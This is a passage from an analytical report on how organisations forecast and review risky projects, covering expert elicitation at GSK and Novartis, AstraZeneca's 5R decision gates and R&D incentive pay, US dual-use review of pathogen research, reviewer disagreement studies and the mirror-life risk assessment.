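The most informative published example concerns fevipiprant, an asthma drug. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-hour workshop with five Novartis experts, two of them from the drug's team. Phase 2 had shown that the drug reduced certain inflammatory cells in patients' sputum, but not whether it prevented asthma attacks. The experts judged that if these cells fell by 65%, attacks would fall by about 33%, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay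 between 12% and 56%.

Novartis wanted at least 40% fewer attacks and a specified improvement in lung function, which gave a 4% probability of success. The probability would have been 41% with a target of 30% fewer attacks and no requirement for lung function. Two companies could therefore agree completely about a drug and still report very different probabilities if they defined success differently.

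The phase 3 results all but ruled out both of Novartis's targets, and the company did not seek approval for asthma. Holzhauer and colleagues say this supports the method, though they don't want to make too much of one example. A failure was 96% likely if the 4% forecast was right, but it would still have been 80% likely if the true chance of success had been 20%. The experts were right that the drug would not meet the lung function target, but they had thought it quite possible that it would meet the target for asthma attacks.

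The forecast also came too late to affect Novartis's decision to start phase 3. Novartis held the workshop as a pilot in July 2019, four years after that decision. The trials were almost complete by then, so it could check the forecast quickly. Holzhauer and colleagues believe that a similar forecast at the time of the decision might have made the company reconsider its assumptions about lung function, but the experts in 2019 had evidence that did not exist four years earlier.

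### Before a drug reaches patients

Early decisions rest on even less evidence. According to *Quantifying the probability of pharmacological success to inform compound progression decisions*, about 15% of the compounds that approach selection as drug candidates enter human trials, and about 10% of those become medicines. These rates imply that about 1.5% of the compounds approaching selection become medicines.

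To inform decisions about drug trials, GSK calculates the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS). *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS)* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the probability that most patients will get enough of the intended biological effect while few are exposed to a safety risk. The intended effect may still turn out not to help with the disease, so PoPS is not the probability that the drug will cure patients.

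Scientists first decide how strong the drug's effect must be, what share of patients must reach it and the most patients that can be at risk. They then use laboratory and animal data to simulate many patient populations, varying the uncertain quantities each time. The probability of pharmacological success at a given dose is the share of simulated populations that meet all the criteria.

In one case, GSK had to choose between two compounds for a disease that damages nerve cells. Both blocked an overactive target in the brain, but in animals, blocking more than 90% of the same target elsewhere in the body had harmed the lungs and kidneys. GSK required at least 80% of patients to have the right balance between blocking in the brain and elsewhere, and fewer than 5% to be at risk. In a typical simulation at the best dose, 87% of patients had the right balance with compound A and 79% with compound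 B. Because 79% is just below the requirement, compound B met it in fewer than half of the simulated populations at any dose. If the requirement had been 75%, compound B would have met it more often than not. The result can therefore depend heavily on a threshold that scientists chose by judgement.

Chen and colleagues report that GSK now expects this probability at every early-phase decision gate.

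### Why the companies kept using it

According to Best's talk, GSK required a one-page summary of the prior and the assurance for all major governance milestones. Someone was therefore already due to read each forecast when it was made, which was not true of the forecasts in Google's contest on language models.

The boards also already needed a probability of success, because drug companies value a project by multiplying its expected rewards by that probability and subtracting its costs. Suppose the rewards are worth 100 and the costs are 70. A board that mistakes 80% power for the probability of success values the project at 10, while a board that uses an assurance of 65% values it at −5. Elicitation therefore improved an existing step instead of adding a new one.

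At GSK, statisticians lead the sessions, maintain the software and write up the results in a standard template. Abellan and colleagues, who come mostly from drug companies, want statisticians to start and lead such discussions, preferably before a trial begins so that the trial's results can't influence the criteria. By contrast, no one was permanently responsible for running the intelligence agencies' prediction market.

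Elicitation may also be less threatening than a prediction market. The experts give reasons that a manager can use in an argument, and Novartis identifies the experts only by letter in the minutes. The company reminds teams that the probability alone does not determine funding, which matters to people who are rewarded for advancing a drug.

Elicitation needs modest time and staff compared with a large trial. A session at GSK takes about half a day and needs two trained facilitators, and Best calls the logistics "extremely challenging". At Novartis, the fevipiprant assessment took about two months, mostly spent finding a date and preparing the dossier. The workshop took 28 hours of staff time, including that of the facilitator and a recorder.

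These explanations for the method's success are plausible, but they rely on accounts by the companies' own statisticians. Other organisations have been slower to adopt the method. Williams writes that assurance is not commonly used in practice, and *A New Comprehensive Approach to Assess the Probability of Success* (2022), which describes Novartis's method, reports that companies often rely on crude industry averages.

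### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

GSK had held 13 elicitations by the end of 2015. Its staff later reported a total of more than 60 in a tutorial at PAGE, a European conference on modelling in drug development. Dallow and colleagues wrote in 2017 that GSK would eventually have to compare many priors with the results of completed trials to learn how good its experts were. Neither GSK nor Novartis appears to have published such a comparison, so the evidence that the forecasts are used is much stronger than the evidence that they are accurate.

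About 60 completed trials would be enough for a rough test of whether GSK's priors are calibrated. If GSK had given each trial a 60% chance of success and the true rate was 42%, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That 18-point gap is similar to the trial leaders' error on their primary outcomes. GSK could learn more by also using the size of each measured effect. If the priors are calibrated, about half of the measured effects should fall in the middle half of the predicted range, after allowing for each trial's random error.

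Such a test would have to include some old trials, because phase 3 can take years. Low forecasts would be the hardest to check, since a board that takes them seriously will cancel the trial. *Pain score distribution*, a 2026 study of surgery for broken elbows, is an example from outside the drug industry. Surgical experts expected similar pain a year after either of two operations, with median scores of 14 and 17 out of 50. The assurance calculation suggested that a trial was unlikely to show that either operation was better for pain. The experts may have underestimated the difference, but surgeons will not find out if they decide against the trial.

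## AstraZeneca's project reviews and the rewards for advancing drugs

GSK and Novartis improved the forecast a board sees before it pays for a trial. AstraZeneca, another large drug company, changed the evidence a project needs to pass a decision gate and tried to stop rewarding teams for the number of drugs they advanced. It has published its success rates from before and after the change.

### How a drug passes the gates

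Development begins when a company nominates a compound as a drug candidate. Safety tests in animals come next, followed by three phases of human trials and a regulator's review, with a decision gate before each step. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, cite these industry averages:

| Step | Average cost | Share of drugs that advance |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | $30 million | 52% |
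| Phase 2 | $70 million | 29% |
| Phase 3 | $310 million | 58% |
| Regulator's review | not given | 91% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 8%, the share of drugs entering phase 1 that win approval.

A weak drug can pass most easily at the gate before phase 2, according to Da Rin and colleagues. Managers there depend much more on the project team's own reading of its early data than they do at the other gates. Before phase 1, regulators expect a standard set of safety data. By phase 3, the company has results from patients, and so much money is at stake that senior managers look closely. Most drugs fail in phase 2, so nobody is likely to blame the team if its drug fails there too.

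Some gates score projects, and a high total can hide a fatal flaw. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery* (2026) proposes scoring a project from 0 to 2 in five areas and advancing it if the weighted total is at least 75 out of 100. A project with full marks in four areas and 0 in an area that carries 25% of the weight would score exactly 75. The proposal therefore includes hard stops, which end a project that scores 0 in certain areas, whatever its total.

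### What AstraZeneca found in its own projects

AstraZeneca had decision gates long before its 2011 reforms. After setbacks with two late-stage drugs, it put John Patterson in charge of development in January 2005. He reviewed all of the company's 70 or 80 molecules and made each team explain its risks. He also tried to introduce "a key decision point for every single project", as he put it in *A crush of Phase III failures triggered an R&D turnaround at AstraZeneca*, a Pharmaceutical Executive interview from about 2007. But he expected researchers to put about 24 small molecules into development each year, up from nine or ten in 2001. Teams therefore had to meet a higher standard while supplying more than twice as many candidates.

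In 2011 AstraZeneca finished a review of 142 small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010, covering the steps from candidate nomination to phase 2. The reviewers sent structured questionnaires to scientists and clinicians from the project teams (Kouros-Mehr, 2014, *Retrospective analysis of a pharmaceutical company's R&D pipeline*). The company had closed 94 of the projects, 33 of them before any human trial. Safety problems caused more than half of the closures, including 82% of those before human trials.

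In 40% of the cases where a drug failed because it did not work, the team said it had lacked either a well-validated animal model or clear evidence linking the drug's target, the molecule it acts on, to the disease. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) also reports that the company passed an unusually high share of drugs through phase 1 and then lost an unusually high share in phase 2. If drugs could enter phase 2 too easily, that would produce this pattern. Of 28 drugs that failed in phase 2 for lack of efficacy, five had entered it on weak clinical evidence.

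The reviewers partly blamed yearly targets. AstraZeneca judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing, so a team gained by advancing anything that met the minimum standard. Some teams added back-up molecules that were only slight variations on the main drug. One project had seven back-ups, which all failed because of the same toxic effect. If seven back-ups each had an independent 10% chance of passing, the company would have a 52% chance of at least one success. If they all shared the same flaw, the chance would stay near 10%, although all seven would still add to the compound count.

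Over 40% of teams in late phase 2 trials reported low confidence in their target on the questionnaires, but people whose project had already closed may have remembered more doubt than they felt at the time. The finding on genetics is more trustworthy, because anyone can check whether genetic evidence existed. Only 27% of phase 2 projects whose teams reported a known genetic link between the target and the human disease had failed by the time of the review, though some may still have been running.

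### Five questions and a change of culture

From 2011, AstraZeneca assessed projects on five questions, which it calls the 5R framework.

| Question | What a team should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Right target | A strong link between the target and the disease, and a biomarker (a measurable sign of the drug's effect) |
| Right tissue | Enough of the drug reaches the intended tissue and has the right effect there |
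| Right safety | A clear margin between useful and harmful doses, and an understanding of side effects and interactions |
| Right patient | Which patients will benefit most, and how the benefits compare with the risks for them |
| Right commercial potential | An advantage over future treatments that health systems or insurers will pay for |

The company added a sixth factor, the right culture. It wanted "truth-seeking" teams that try to find out whether a drug works, rather than "progression-driven" teams that try to get it to the next phase. Without this change, the five questions might have made little difference, since a team that wants to advance its drug can usually find some answer to each one.

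At a gate, teams now had to explain how they expected the drug to affect the disease, and the company encouraged them to look for biomarkers and for the patients most likely to respond. AstraZeneca also cut the number of drugs in early development. In BioSpace's *Getting “Good Kills”* (2018), Mene Pangalos, who led the reforms, describes a good decision to stop as one where "I've tested the hypothesis and it does or doesn't work".

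A company can learn from a failed trial only if the trial had a clear hypothesis and the right measurements. AstraZeneca's rival Pfizer reviewed its record and found that many programmes had not shown how strongly the drug affected its target. When such a drug failed in phase 2, the team could not tell whether the drug was too weak or the target was wrong. The company might then drop a good target, or spend years on another drug for a bad target.

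AstraZeneca later added a structured assessment of each drug's benefits and risks, which helps managers decide whether to invest in the next phase. *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products* (2023) lists reasons others in the industry have resisted such assessments, including inertia, unclear definitions and the fact that not all regulators require them.

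### From 4% to 19%

The share of AstraZeneca's drug candidates that succeeded from nomination through the end of phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005 to 2010 to 19% in 2012 to 2016. Over the same periods, the industry average fell from 6% to 4%, according to an Endpoints News article on Pangalos's departure from the company. The improvement at each step may have been smaller, since raising the success rate by just under half at each of the four steps from nomination to the end of phase 3 would multiply the overall rate by 4.75.

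Later figures are vaguer. A Royal Society profile credits Pangalos with helping to improve productivity more than sixfold and to launch over 20 new medicines. "Productivity" could mean the success rate, the number of medicines per dollar or something else, so the sixfold figure does not extend the earlier series. In 2018 Pangalos called the company's success rate "a blip" and said it would need to last another five or ten years. AstraZeneca (2021) still quoted the 19% figure in a brochure.

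It is uncertain how much of this improvement came from the framework. AstraZeneca did not keep some projects under the old rules for comparison. In about 2007, its median drug took almost nine years to get from formal safety tests to approval, so few drugs nominated after the 2011 reforms could have finished phase 3 by 2016. Many of the drugs in phase 3 must have passed their early gates under the old rules, so the 19% almost certainly combines the success rates of different drugs at different steps.

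AstraZeneca reformed after a bad period, so some recovery was likely anyway. But 4% was not far below the industry's 6%, so a return to normal luck would explain only a small part of the rise. AstraZeneca may also have benefited from a general improvement, which would make its comparison with the industry less secure. *The endless frontier?* (2020) found that failure rates had fallen across the industry at every stage of development, although the fall in phase 3 was not statistically significant. The paper suggests better validation of targets and better selection of patients as causes, and both are part of AstraZeneca's framework.

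The company made many other changes at the same time. Precision medicine, which matches drugs to the patients most likely to benefit, grew from 10% of its pipeline in 2009 to 90%. *Six decades of evidence* (2026) also lists new methods of modelling doses and testing safety, and concludes that the success rates can't isolate the effect of any one change. Some of these changes came from the framework itself, since its "right patient" question calls for precision medicine. But without advances in genetics and cancer biology, teams would often have had no good answer to that question. Another lab that copied the five questions without comparable scientific knowledge might gain much less.

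BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objects that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that new biology would be a better test. A company can raise its success rate by avoiding difficult problems. Suppose ten drugs for familiar targets each have a 20% chance of success and are worth 1 if they succeed, while ten drugs for new targets each have an 8% chance and are worth 4. The first group has the higher success rate, but its total expected value is 2, compared with 3.2 for the second.

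Everyone who wrote AstraZeneca's two published analyses was an employee and shareholder. The first appeared in May 2014, while the company was resisting a $117 billion takeover offer from Pfizer and had a strong incentive to show that its research was improving.

The most convincing evidence for the gates comes from that first analysis, which found that by 2014 success rates had risen before human trials and in phase 2 but fallen in phase 1. Better science alone should have raised all three. A stricter gate before phase 2 could explain this pattern, because it would stop more drugs at the end of phase 1 and let stronger ones through. The company acknowledged that it was too early to be sure. AstraZeneca could test the framework more directly by recording each project's ratings on the five questions at a gate, then checking years later whether higher-rated projects succeeded more often.

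### Paying managers to advance drugs

While AstraZeneca was turning against targets for advancing drugs, much of the industry was adopting them. Da Rin and colleagues collected the pay policies of 42 large drug companies and found that the share tying part of executives' variable pay to research and development goals rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. These goals often include moving a certain number of drugs to the next phase. Among companies that disclosed the weight, research and development goals determined about a quarter of variable pay on average. Amgen based 30% of its executives' annual incentive in 2020 on them, including 10% for advancing its early pipeline.

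A manager who earns a bonus for starting a phase 2 trial gets it whether the drug has a 40% or a 5% chance of success. To test whether such bonuses lead to worse decisions, the researchers compared drugs a company invented itself with drugs it licensed from another firm, usually a start-up. Licensing is expensive, and the company typically owes the other firm more money each time the drug advances. Managers therefore examine licensed drugs closely and have less freedom to push a weak one forward. If the bonuses do lead to worse decisions, the effect should be larger for the company's own drugs.

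The data cover 3,802 projects between 2006 and 2020, where a project is one drug for one disease.

| Step | Own drugs that advanced | Licensed drugs that advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Phase 2 | 24.8% | 34.7% |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 67.1% |
| Regulator's review | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| All four steps | 5.3% | 13.6% |

Companies may simply be good at buying promising drugs, so these gaps alone aren't evidence that pay matters. The researchers tested whether the gap was wider at companies with research-linked pay, after adjusting for the disease area, the type of drug and differences between companies. In phase 2 it was wider by 12 to 25 percentage points, depending on the adjustments. Companies' own drugs did 3 to 11 points better than licensed ones where there was no such pay, and 9 to 13 points worse where there was. These differences are large, given that only about 30%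 of all drugs pass phase 2.

The timing also fits, because the gap showed no clear trend before companies introduced the pay and widened afterwards, while the success rate of licensed drugs stayed about the same. Companies also kept more of their own projects going, about one more after four years and two more after nine. Skill at choosing which drugs to license doesn't seem to explain the gap, since companies with research-linked pay were no better at it than others. Nor do cancellations for business reasons, which are more common among a company's own drugs, since the result did not change when the researchers left those projects out.

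The pay schemes were not randomly assigned, however. A company that starts paying for research goals may also hire a new research chief or change its strategy, which could affect its own drugs more than licensed ones. The measure of pay is also crude. It covers any research goal in top executives' pay, including winning approvals, which a weak drug is unlikely to do, and it leaves out what the managers of individual projects earned.

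The damage appeared only in phase 2. In phase 1, research-linked pay may even have narrowed the gap, but this is hard to interpret because a drug "succeeds" in phase 1 by entering phase 2. Managers could raise that success rate by pushing weak drugs forward as well as by developing better ones.

The effect also looks too large for a few extra projects to explain. The median company had six projects of its own. If 30% of those would pass phase 2, and the company added two that were certain to fail, its success rate would fall by 7.5 points, to 22.5%. The comparison is rough because the project count covers all phases, but it suggests that weak projects also replaced better ones, or that something besides pay was changing.

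### Why failing projects survive

People have reasons besides bonuses to keep developing weak drugs. *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses the barriers to "quick-kill" strategies, which aim to stop bad drugs earlier. One barrier is that a team faces few consequences when its drug fails. When a company finally stops a weak project, it treats the failure as a normal risk, and "team members may be praised for their perseverance". A team that stops its own drug early may get no such praise.

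In The Medicine Maker's interview *Accepting R&D Failure*, Dennis Lendrem, a co-author of the paper, describes a 1990 meeting about whether to apply to begin human trials of a drug with poor early data. Some people opposed another safety study because it would cause delay and might produce more bad news. The company also had a yearly quota of such applications to meet. Lendrem thought the company should either run the study or drop the drug. He also blames optimism and the wish to justify money already spent. A Novartis executive said that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should", at a cost of about $11 million per drug, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004).

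Lendrem thinks attempts to speed up development made the problem worse. Companies began to do tasks at the same time instead of one after another, which helps the few drugs that succeed but raises the cost of the many that fail. AstraZeneca did this as part of Patterson's reforms. It could lose 12 to 18 months between phases 2 and 3, so it began making material and designing studies for phase 3 before it had the phase 2 results. If this preparation costs $20 million and 70% of drugs fail phase 2, the company wastes an average of $14 million per drug. Having already spent the $20 million may also make the company more reluctant to stop a project.

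Lendrem recommends showing managers what else they could do with the money, which makes stopping one drug a choice to start another. A board can ask which of two drugs should get the next $70 million, instead of asking a team to give up a drug on which it has spent $40 million.

Stopping drugs early also means losing some that would have worked. Suppose 100 drugs are ready for phase 2 and 30 of them would pass. A quick test stops 42 of the 70 that would fail, but also three of the 30 that would pass. The success rate in phase 2 rises from 30% to 49%. At the average costs and success rates above, the company saves about $4.1 billion on trials and loses between one and two approved medicines. Leaving aside the cost of the test, this is worthwhile only if each lost medicine would have earned less than about $2.6 billion. The success rate rises by the same amount whatever the lost medicines would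 have earned, so the company can't use it to judge whether it was right to use the test.

For the same reason, a long list of cancelled projects is not evidence of good judgement. GSK stopped more than 30 programmes in 2017, and Novartis announced in 2018 that it was abandoning about 20% of its research projects. GSK's research chief, Hal Barron, wanted to change what the company rewarded, because "if you reward progression, you will get progression". BioSpace reported that GSK and AstraZeneca were both adjusting their incentives, but gave no results.

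Eli Lilly set up a separate unit, Chorus, to make early decisions about drugs. Chorus is small, operates independently within the company and takes drugs from candidate selection to the first good evidence that they work in patients (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015, *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D*). Staff whose job ends at that point should have less reason to push a weak drug into phase 3. The unit had lasted a decade by 2015, so Lilly evidently thought it worth keeping. To show that Chorus makes better decisions, Lilly would need to compare the phase 3 results of Chorus's drugs with those of ordinary teams' drugs, and find out whether any drug that Chorus rejected later succeeded at another company.

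## Reviewing hazardous biology experiments before they start

Drug companies review projects mainly because a drug might fail, but an experiment on a dangerous microbe can also do harm by succeeding, for example by producing a strain that spreads more easily. US laboratories review such experiments for two kinds of risk before they start. Biosafety review covers accidents, such as a researcher catching an infection. Dual-use review covers the risk that someone could misuse the results, or that the experiment might create something more dangerous than what it started with.

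Most of these rules are conditions of federal funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets biosafety rules for the institutions it supports, and a government-wide policy covers dual-use research. Private laboratories that take no federal money are largely exempt from both.

### One tuberculosis proposal

Suppose a university researcher wants NIH money to find out which genes help tuberculosis bacteria survive an antibiotic. The work involves altering the bacteria's genes, and some altered strains might resist treatment better than the originals.

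The principal investigator, the researcher in charge, makes the first risk assessment and proposes a level of containment. The university's biosafety committee then reviews both. According to *Guidelines needed for the use of AI*, the committee must have at least five members, including two local people with no other connection to the institution. It checks the staff's training, the facilities, the protective equipment and the plans for spills. The researcher needs the committee's approval, and the committee must ask NIH before lowering the containment level of any project (NIH, 2026).

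On the separate question of dual use, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), which the White House approved in July 2026, lists seven worrying outcomes. An experiment might make an agent more harmful, weaken immunity or vaccines against it, help it resist treatment or detection, help it spread, change which hosts or tissues it infects, make a population more susceptible to it, or recreate an extinct agent. If research aims at one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing it, and the consequences for society could be serious, the policy calls it dangerous gain-of-function research and bars federal funding. Research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead after review.

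| Who | What they do | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | States in writing whether the work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research | Can redesign or withdraw the proposal |
| Biosafety committee | Reviews containment, training and emergency plans | The experiment at that institution |
| Institutional dual-use committee, with at least five experts | Writes a risk-benefit analysis with the investigator | No explicit veto, but it reports to the funder |
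| University's designated official | Certifies that the application is accurate | The application |
| Funding agency | Checks the investigator's statement and decides on the grant | The money |
| National review body | Assesses the full analysis, normally within 90 days | Makes a recommendation to the funder |

The tuberculosis researcher should probably answer that the work might produce resistance. The researcher and the dual-use committee would then write an initial risk-benefit analysis. If NIH wanted to fund the project, the researcher and committee would add a fuller analysis, with a plan to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.

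If the researcher answers no, the proposal skips most of this. The university must still confirm the answer, and the funder must check it for every proposal it is considering, but both rely mainly on the researcher's description. The national body may also audit up to 25% of negative answers each year. The process relies just as much on the researcher once the work begins, because if a strain turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the researcher has to notice, stop work and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the problem can lead to a loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

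This resembles the structured reviews at drug companies, but the criteria are much vaguer. The policy counts an outcome as potential if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are possible "but highly unlikely", but it gives no numbers. One reviewer might take "highly unlikely" to mean below 5%, and another below 0.1%. If the break-even probability were 0.1%, as in the earlier example of a hazardous release, an experiment with a 1% chance of serious harm would be far too risky, yet the first reviewer would not send it for further review.

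### From lists of pathogens to a funding ban

The older rules were easier to apply because they used lists. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, describe the 2014 dual-use policy, which applied to experiments that involved any of 15 listed agents and fell into any of seven categories. Separate guidance from 2017 covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic because of how researchers had enhanced them.

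In May 2024 the government combined the two into one policy and extended it to more research. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review. The policy was still narrower than one proposed the year before, according to a Science article reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center as *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus when he spoke to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times. He found it clearer than the old guidance, but objected that the public would get no detailed information about the risky research the government evaluated.

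The policy took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order to replace it and, in the meantime, suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Implementation Update* first encouraged researchers to check their own projects. In June, NIH announced it would end support for such research by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

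More than 40 suspensions followed. At least 22 affected tuberculosis awards, according to the Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on the disease. NIH had flagged twelve of these because the research might make the bacteria resist treatment or detection. The group replied that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how resistance arises, much like the proposal above, and that all had passed peer review and complied with existing biohazard rules.

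NIH's leaders and its scientific staff disagreed about how to choose the projects. Staff at its infectious disease institute had listed those that might fit the order's definition, then removed the ones they thought did not. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, told them to submit the full list. The Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, says he overrode experts who had judged nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies safe. In a reply reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" when their job was to identify every project that could fall under the definition.

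NIH may have read the order correctly, but a pause has drawbacks, and someone still had to decide which projects were dangerous. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects paused until NIH had written its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, still described them as paused. By then, some had been waiting about 16 months for a decision.

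The July 2026 policy replaced the 2024 policy, which had absorbed earlier ones. It gave the government 90 days to set up the national review body and universities 180 days to set up their dual-use committees. Funding agencies have 120 days to issue guidance according to one passage and 180 according to another, so the new system may not be complete until January 2027. The ban does not cover purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern.

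Federal officials present the policy as a simplification. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, describes a single clear standard that replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies". Lipsitch was less sure this time, saying in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials implement it.

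Lipsitch has a good case. The policy allows research that might be dangerous gain-of-function research to proceed after review, but its definitions section says that a risk mitigation plan is not a plan for allowing such research. A university lawyer could reasonably advise a researcher to avoid the whole area.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but argues that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). That would reduce accidents, but it would not address the risk that someone might misuse a published result.

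NIH is also rewriting its biosafety rules. The current rules cover work with engineered genetic material, so they don't require committee review when a laboratory grows a natural pathogen, although other laws may apply. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover natural microbes that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions. It would also let a single committee member approve some lower-risk work, which would leave the full committee more time for harder cases. NIH stopped taking comments on 19 October and had not issued a final version by mid-November.

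### How often reviewers agree

The best direct evidence on dual-use review comes from *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025). In the study, 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students assessed four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. One team had altered a cockroach-killing fungus to make it better at evading the insects' immune defences. iGEM's organisers later classed that project as a near miss and added new rules.

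Participants read a short packet on each project, answered questions adapted from the government's guide, and rated the overall dual-use risk from 1 to 5. They also judged whether the team should take any of eight precautions, ranging from more training to stopping the project. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project. On some projects their risk ratings covered four of the five scores, and they disagreed substantially about which precautions to require.

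Experience did not lead to agreement about the field either. When Greene and colleagues asked what share of current synthetic biology research had dual-use potential, experts answered 46% on average and students 48%, but the experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100% and varied more than the students' did.

These reviewers worked alone, while real committees discuss a project before deciding. Discussion might bring their views closer, as it did for the AI safety researchers who compared research proposals in TASTE. Even so, a committee of five reflects only the views of the people who happen to be on it. Suppose each member votes independently on whether to require a change to an experiment, and the majority decides.

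| Share of all qualified reviewers who would require the change | Chance that two reviewers disagree | Chance that two committees of five disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

Committees help a lot when most reviewers already agree, but not when the profession is evenly split. In that case, two universities could reach opposite decisions about the same experiment half the time. Larger committees would not change this, but clearer criteria might. For example, each reviewer could write down a probability for each of the seven outcomes before a meeting, which would show whether they disagreed about the biology or about how much risk to accept.

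Low agreement is common in other scientific reviews too. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. It tested factors including the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and most of the effects on agreement were small. A university therefore probably can't fix low agreement just by choosing more experienced reviewers.

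Some institutions also have few biosafety staff. Gillum and colleagues surveyed biosafety professionals in spring 2024, and 520 respondents worked in the United States. Among those who gave a staffing figure for their institution, 22% reported at most one biosafety or biosecurity specialist. When asked whether their workplace did research covered by the dual-use policy, about 12% of those who answered did not know. Larger teams described more effective ways to report violations, such as anonymous hotlines. But they also worked at institutions that did more high-risk research, so the survey can't show that hiring more staff would improve reporting.

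Some institutions review more experiments than the rules require. About 52% of the academic respondents said their workplace conducted dual-use reviews of experiments the policy didn't cover, compared with 28% of those at commercial organisations. These extra reviews matter because none of the four iGEM projects would have needed a formal review under US policy.

Even specialised laboratories can have gaps in their risk assessments. *State of the art in biosafety at the European National Reference Laboratories* reports incomplete assessments at European laboratories that handle prions, the misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as BSE. It warns that a laboratory may then apply generic precautions and underestimate the risks of a particular agent.

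### Nobody scores the reviewers

These studies measure agreement, staffing and procedure, so they can't show whether review prevents accidents or stops the right experiments. If serious accidents were rare, a committee would have a clean record for years whether it approved every experiment or refused them all.

Reviewers could still learn from more frequent events. An investigator and a committee could each estimate the probability that an altered strain will become more resistant, and the laboratory would often know the answer within months. Suppose committees across the country gave each of 300 approved experiments a 1% chance of an unexpected dangerous change, so that they expected about three such changes in total. If nine occurred, the reviewers would almost certainly have been too optimistic, because a true rate of 1% would produce at least nine less than 1% of the time. No single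 university would have enough cases to find this out, but the national review body might. It still could not score forecasts for experiments it refused, because they would have no results.

The recent reforms should produce better records. Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees. Its draft policy would also require institutions to use a standard form for minutes and to report all incidents publicly, including minor ones. The national body must report its recommendations every year. But the July 2026 policy does not require reviewers to state probabilities, nor does it require anyone to compare the reviewers' judgements with the results.

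It also does little about one conflict of interest. Members of a dual-use committee must have no conflict of interest in the research they review, but they write the analysis with the investigator, and their university may lose a grant if they find too much risk. The national body is meant to correct for this, and it must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts. But it mostly sees cases that an investigator, university or funder has already flagged.

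### Mirror life

A list of known pathogens can't include an organism that nobody has made, such as a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, and natural life consistently uses one form of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Some biologists had a long-term goal of making a mirror cell, partly to understand how life works. Mirror molecules also break down slowly in the body, which could make them useful as drugs.

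Under the 2014 policy, a project to build a mirror cell would not have needed dual-use review unless it also used a listed agent. Scientists raised the danger themselves in December 2024, when 38 of them published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell, and specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and biosecurity.

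The group asked whether anyone could build a mirror bacterium, whether it could survive outside a laboratory, and whether anything would control it there. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria often recognise molecules by their shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape many of these defences in people, animals and plants. The group thought building one would take at least ten years. It recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

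Adamala gave up the goal of building a mirror cell. Scientists developing mirror molecules as drugs gave up much less, because the group did not ask scientists to stop making those molecules.

The assessment worked like a red team in which some members were attacking their own plans. The warning is more credible because these researchers had wanted to build the cell. Drug teams rarely stop their own projects so readily, though they usually have much more money and work to lose than anyone had in a cell that was at least a decade away. The group's range of expertise was also important, since a synthetic biologist may know how to build a cell but not how a plant's immune system would respond to it, and a university committee of five is unlikely to cover all these fields. Nobody can score the group's main judgement, because testing it directly would mean building the organism.

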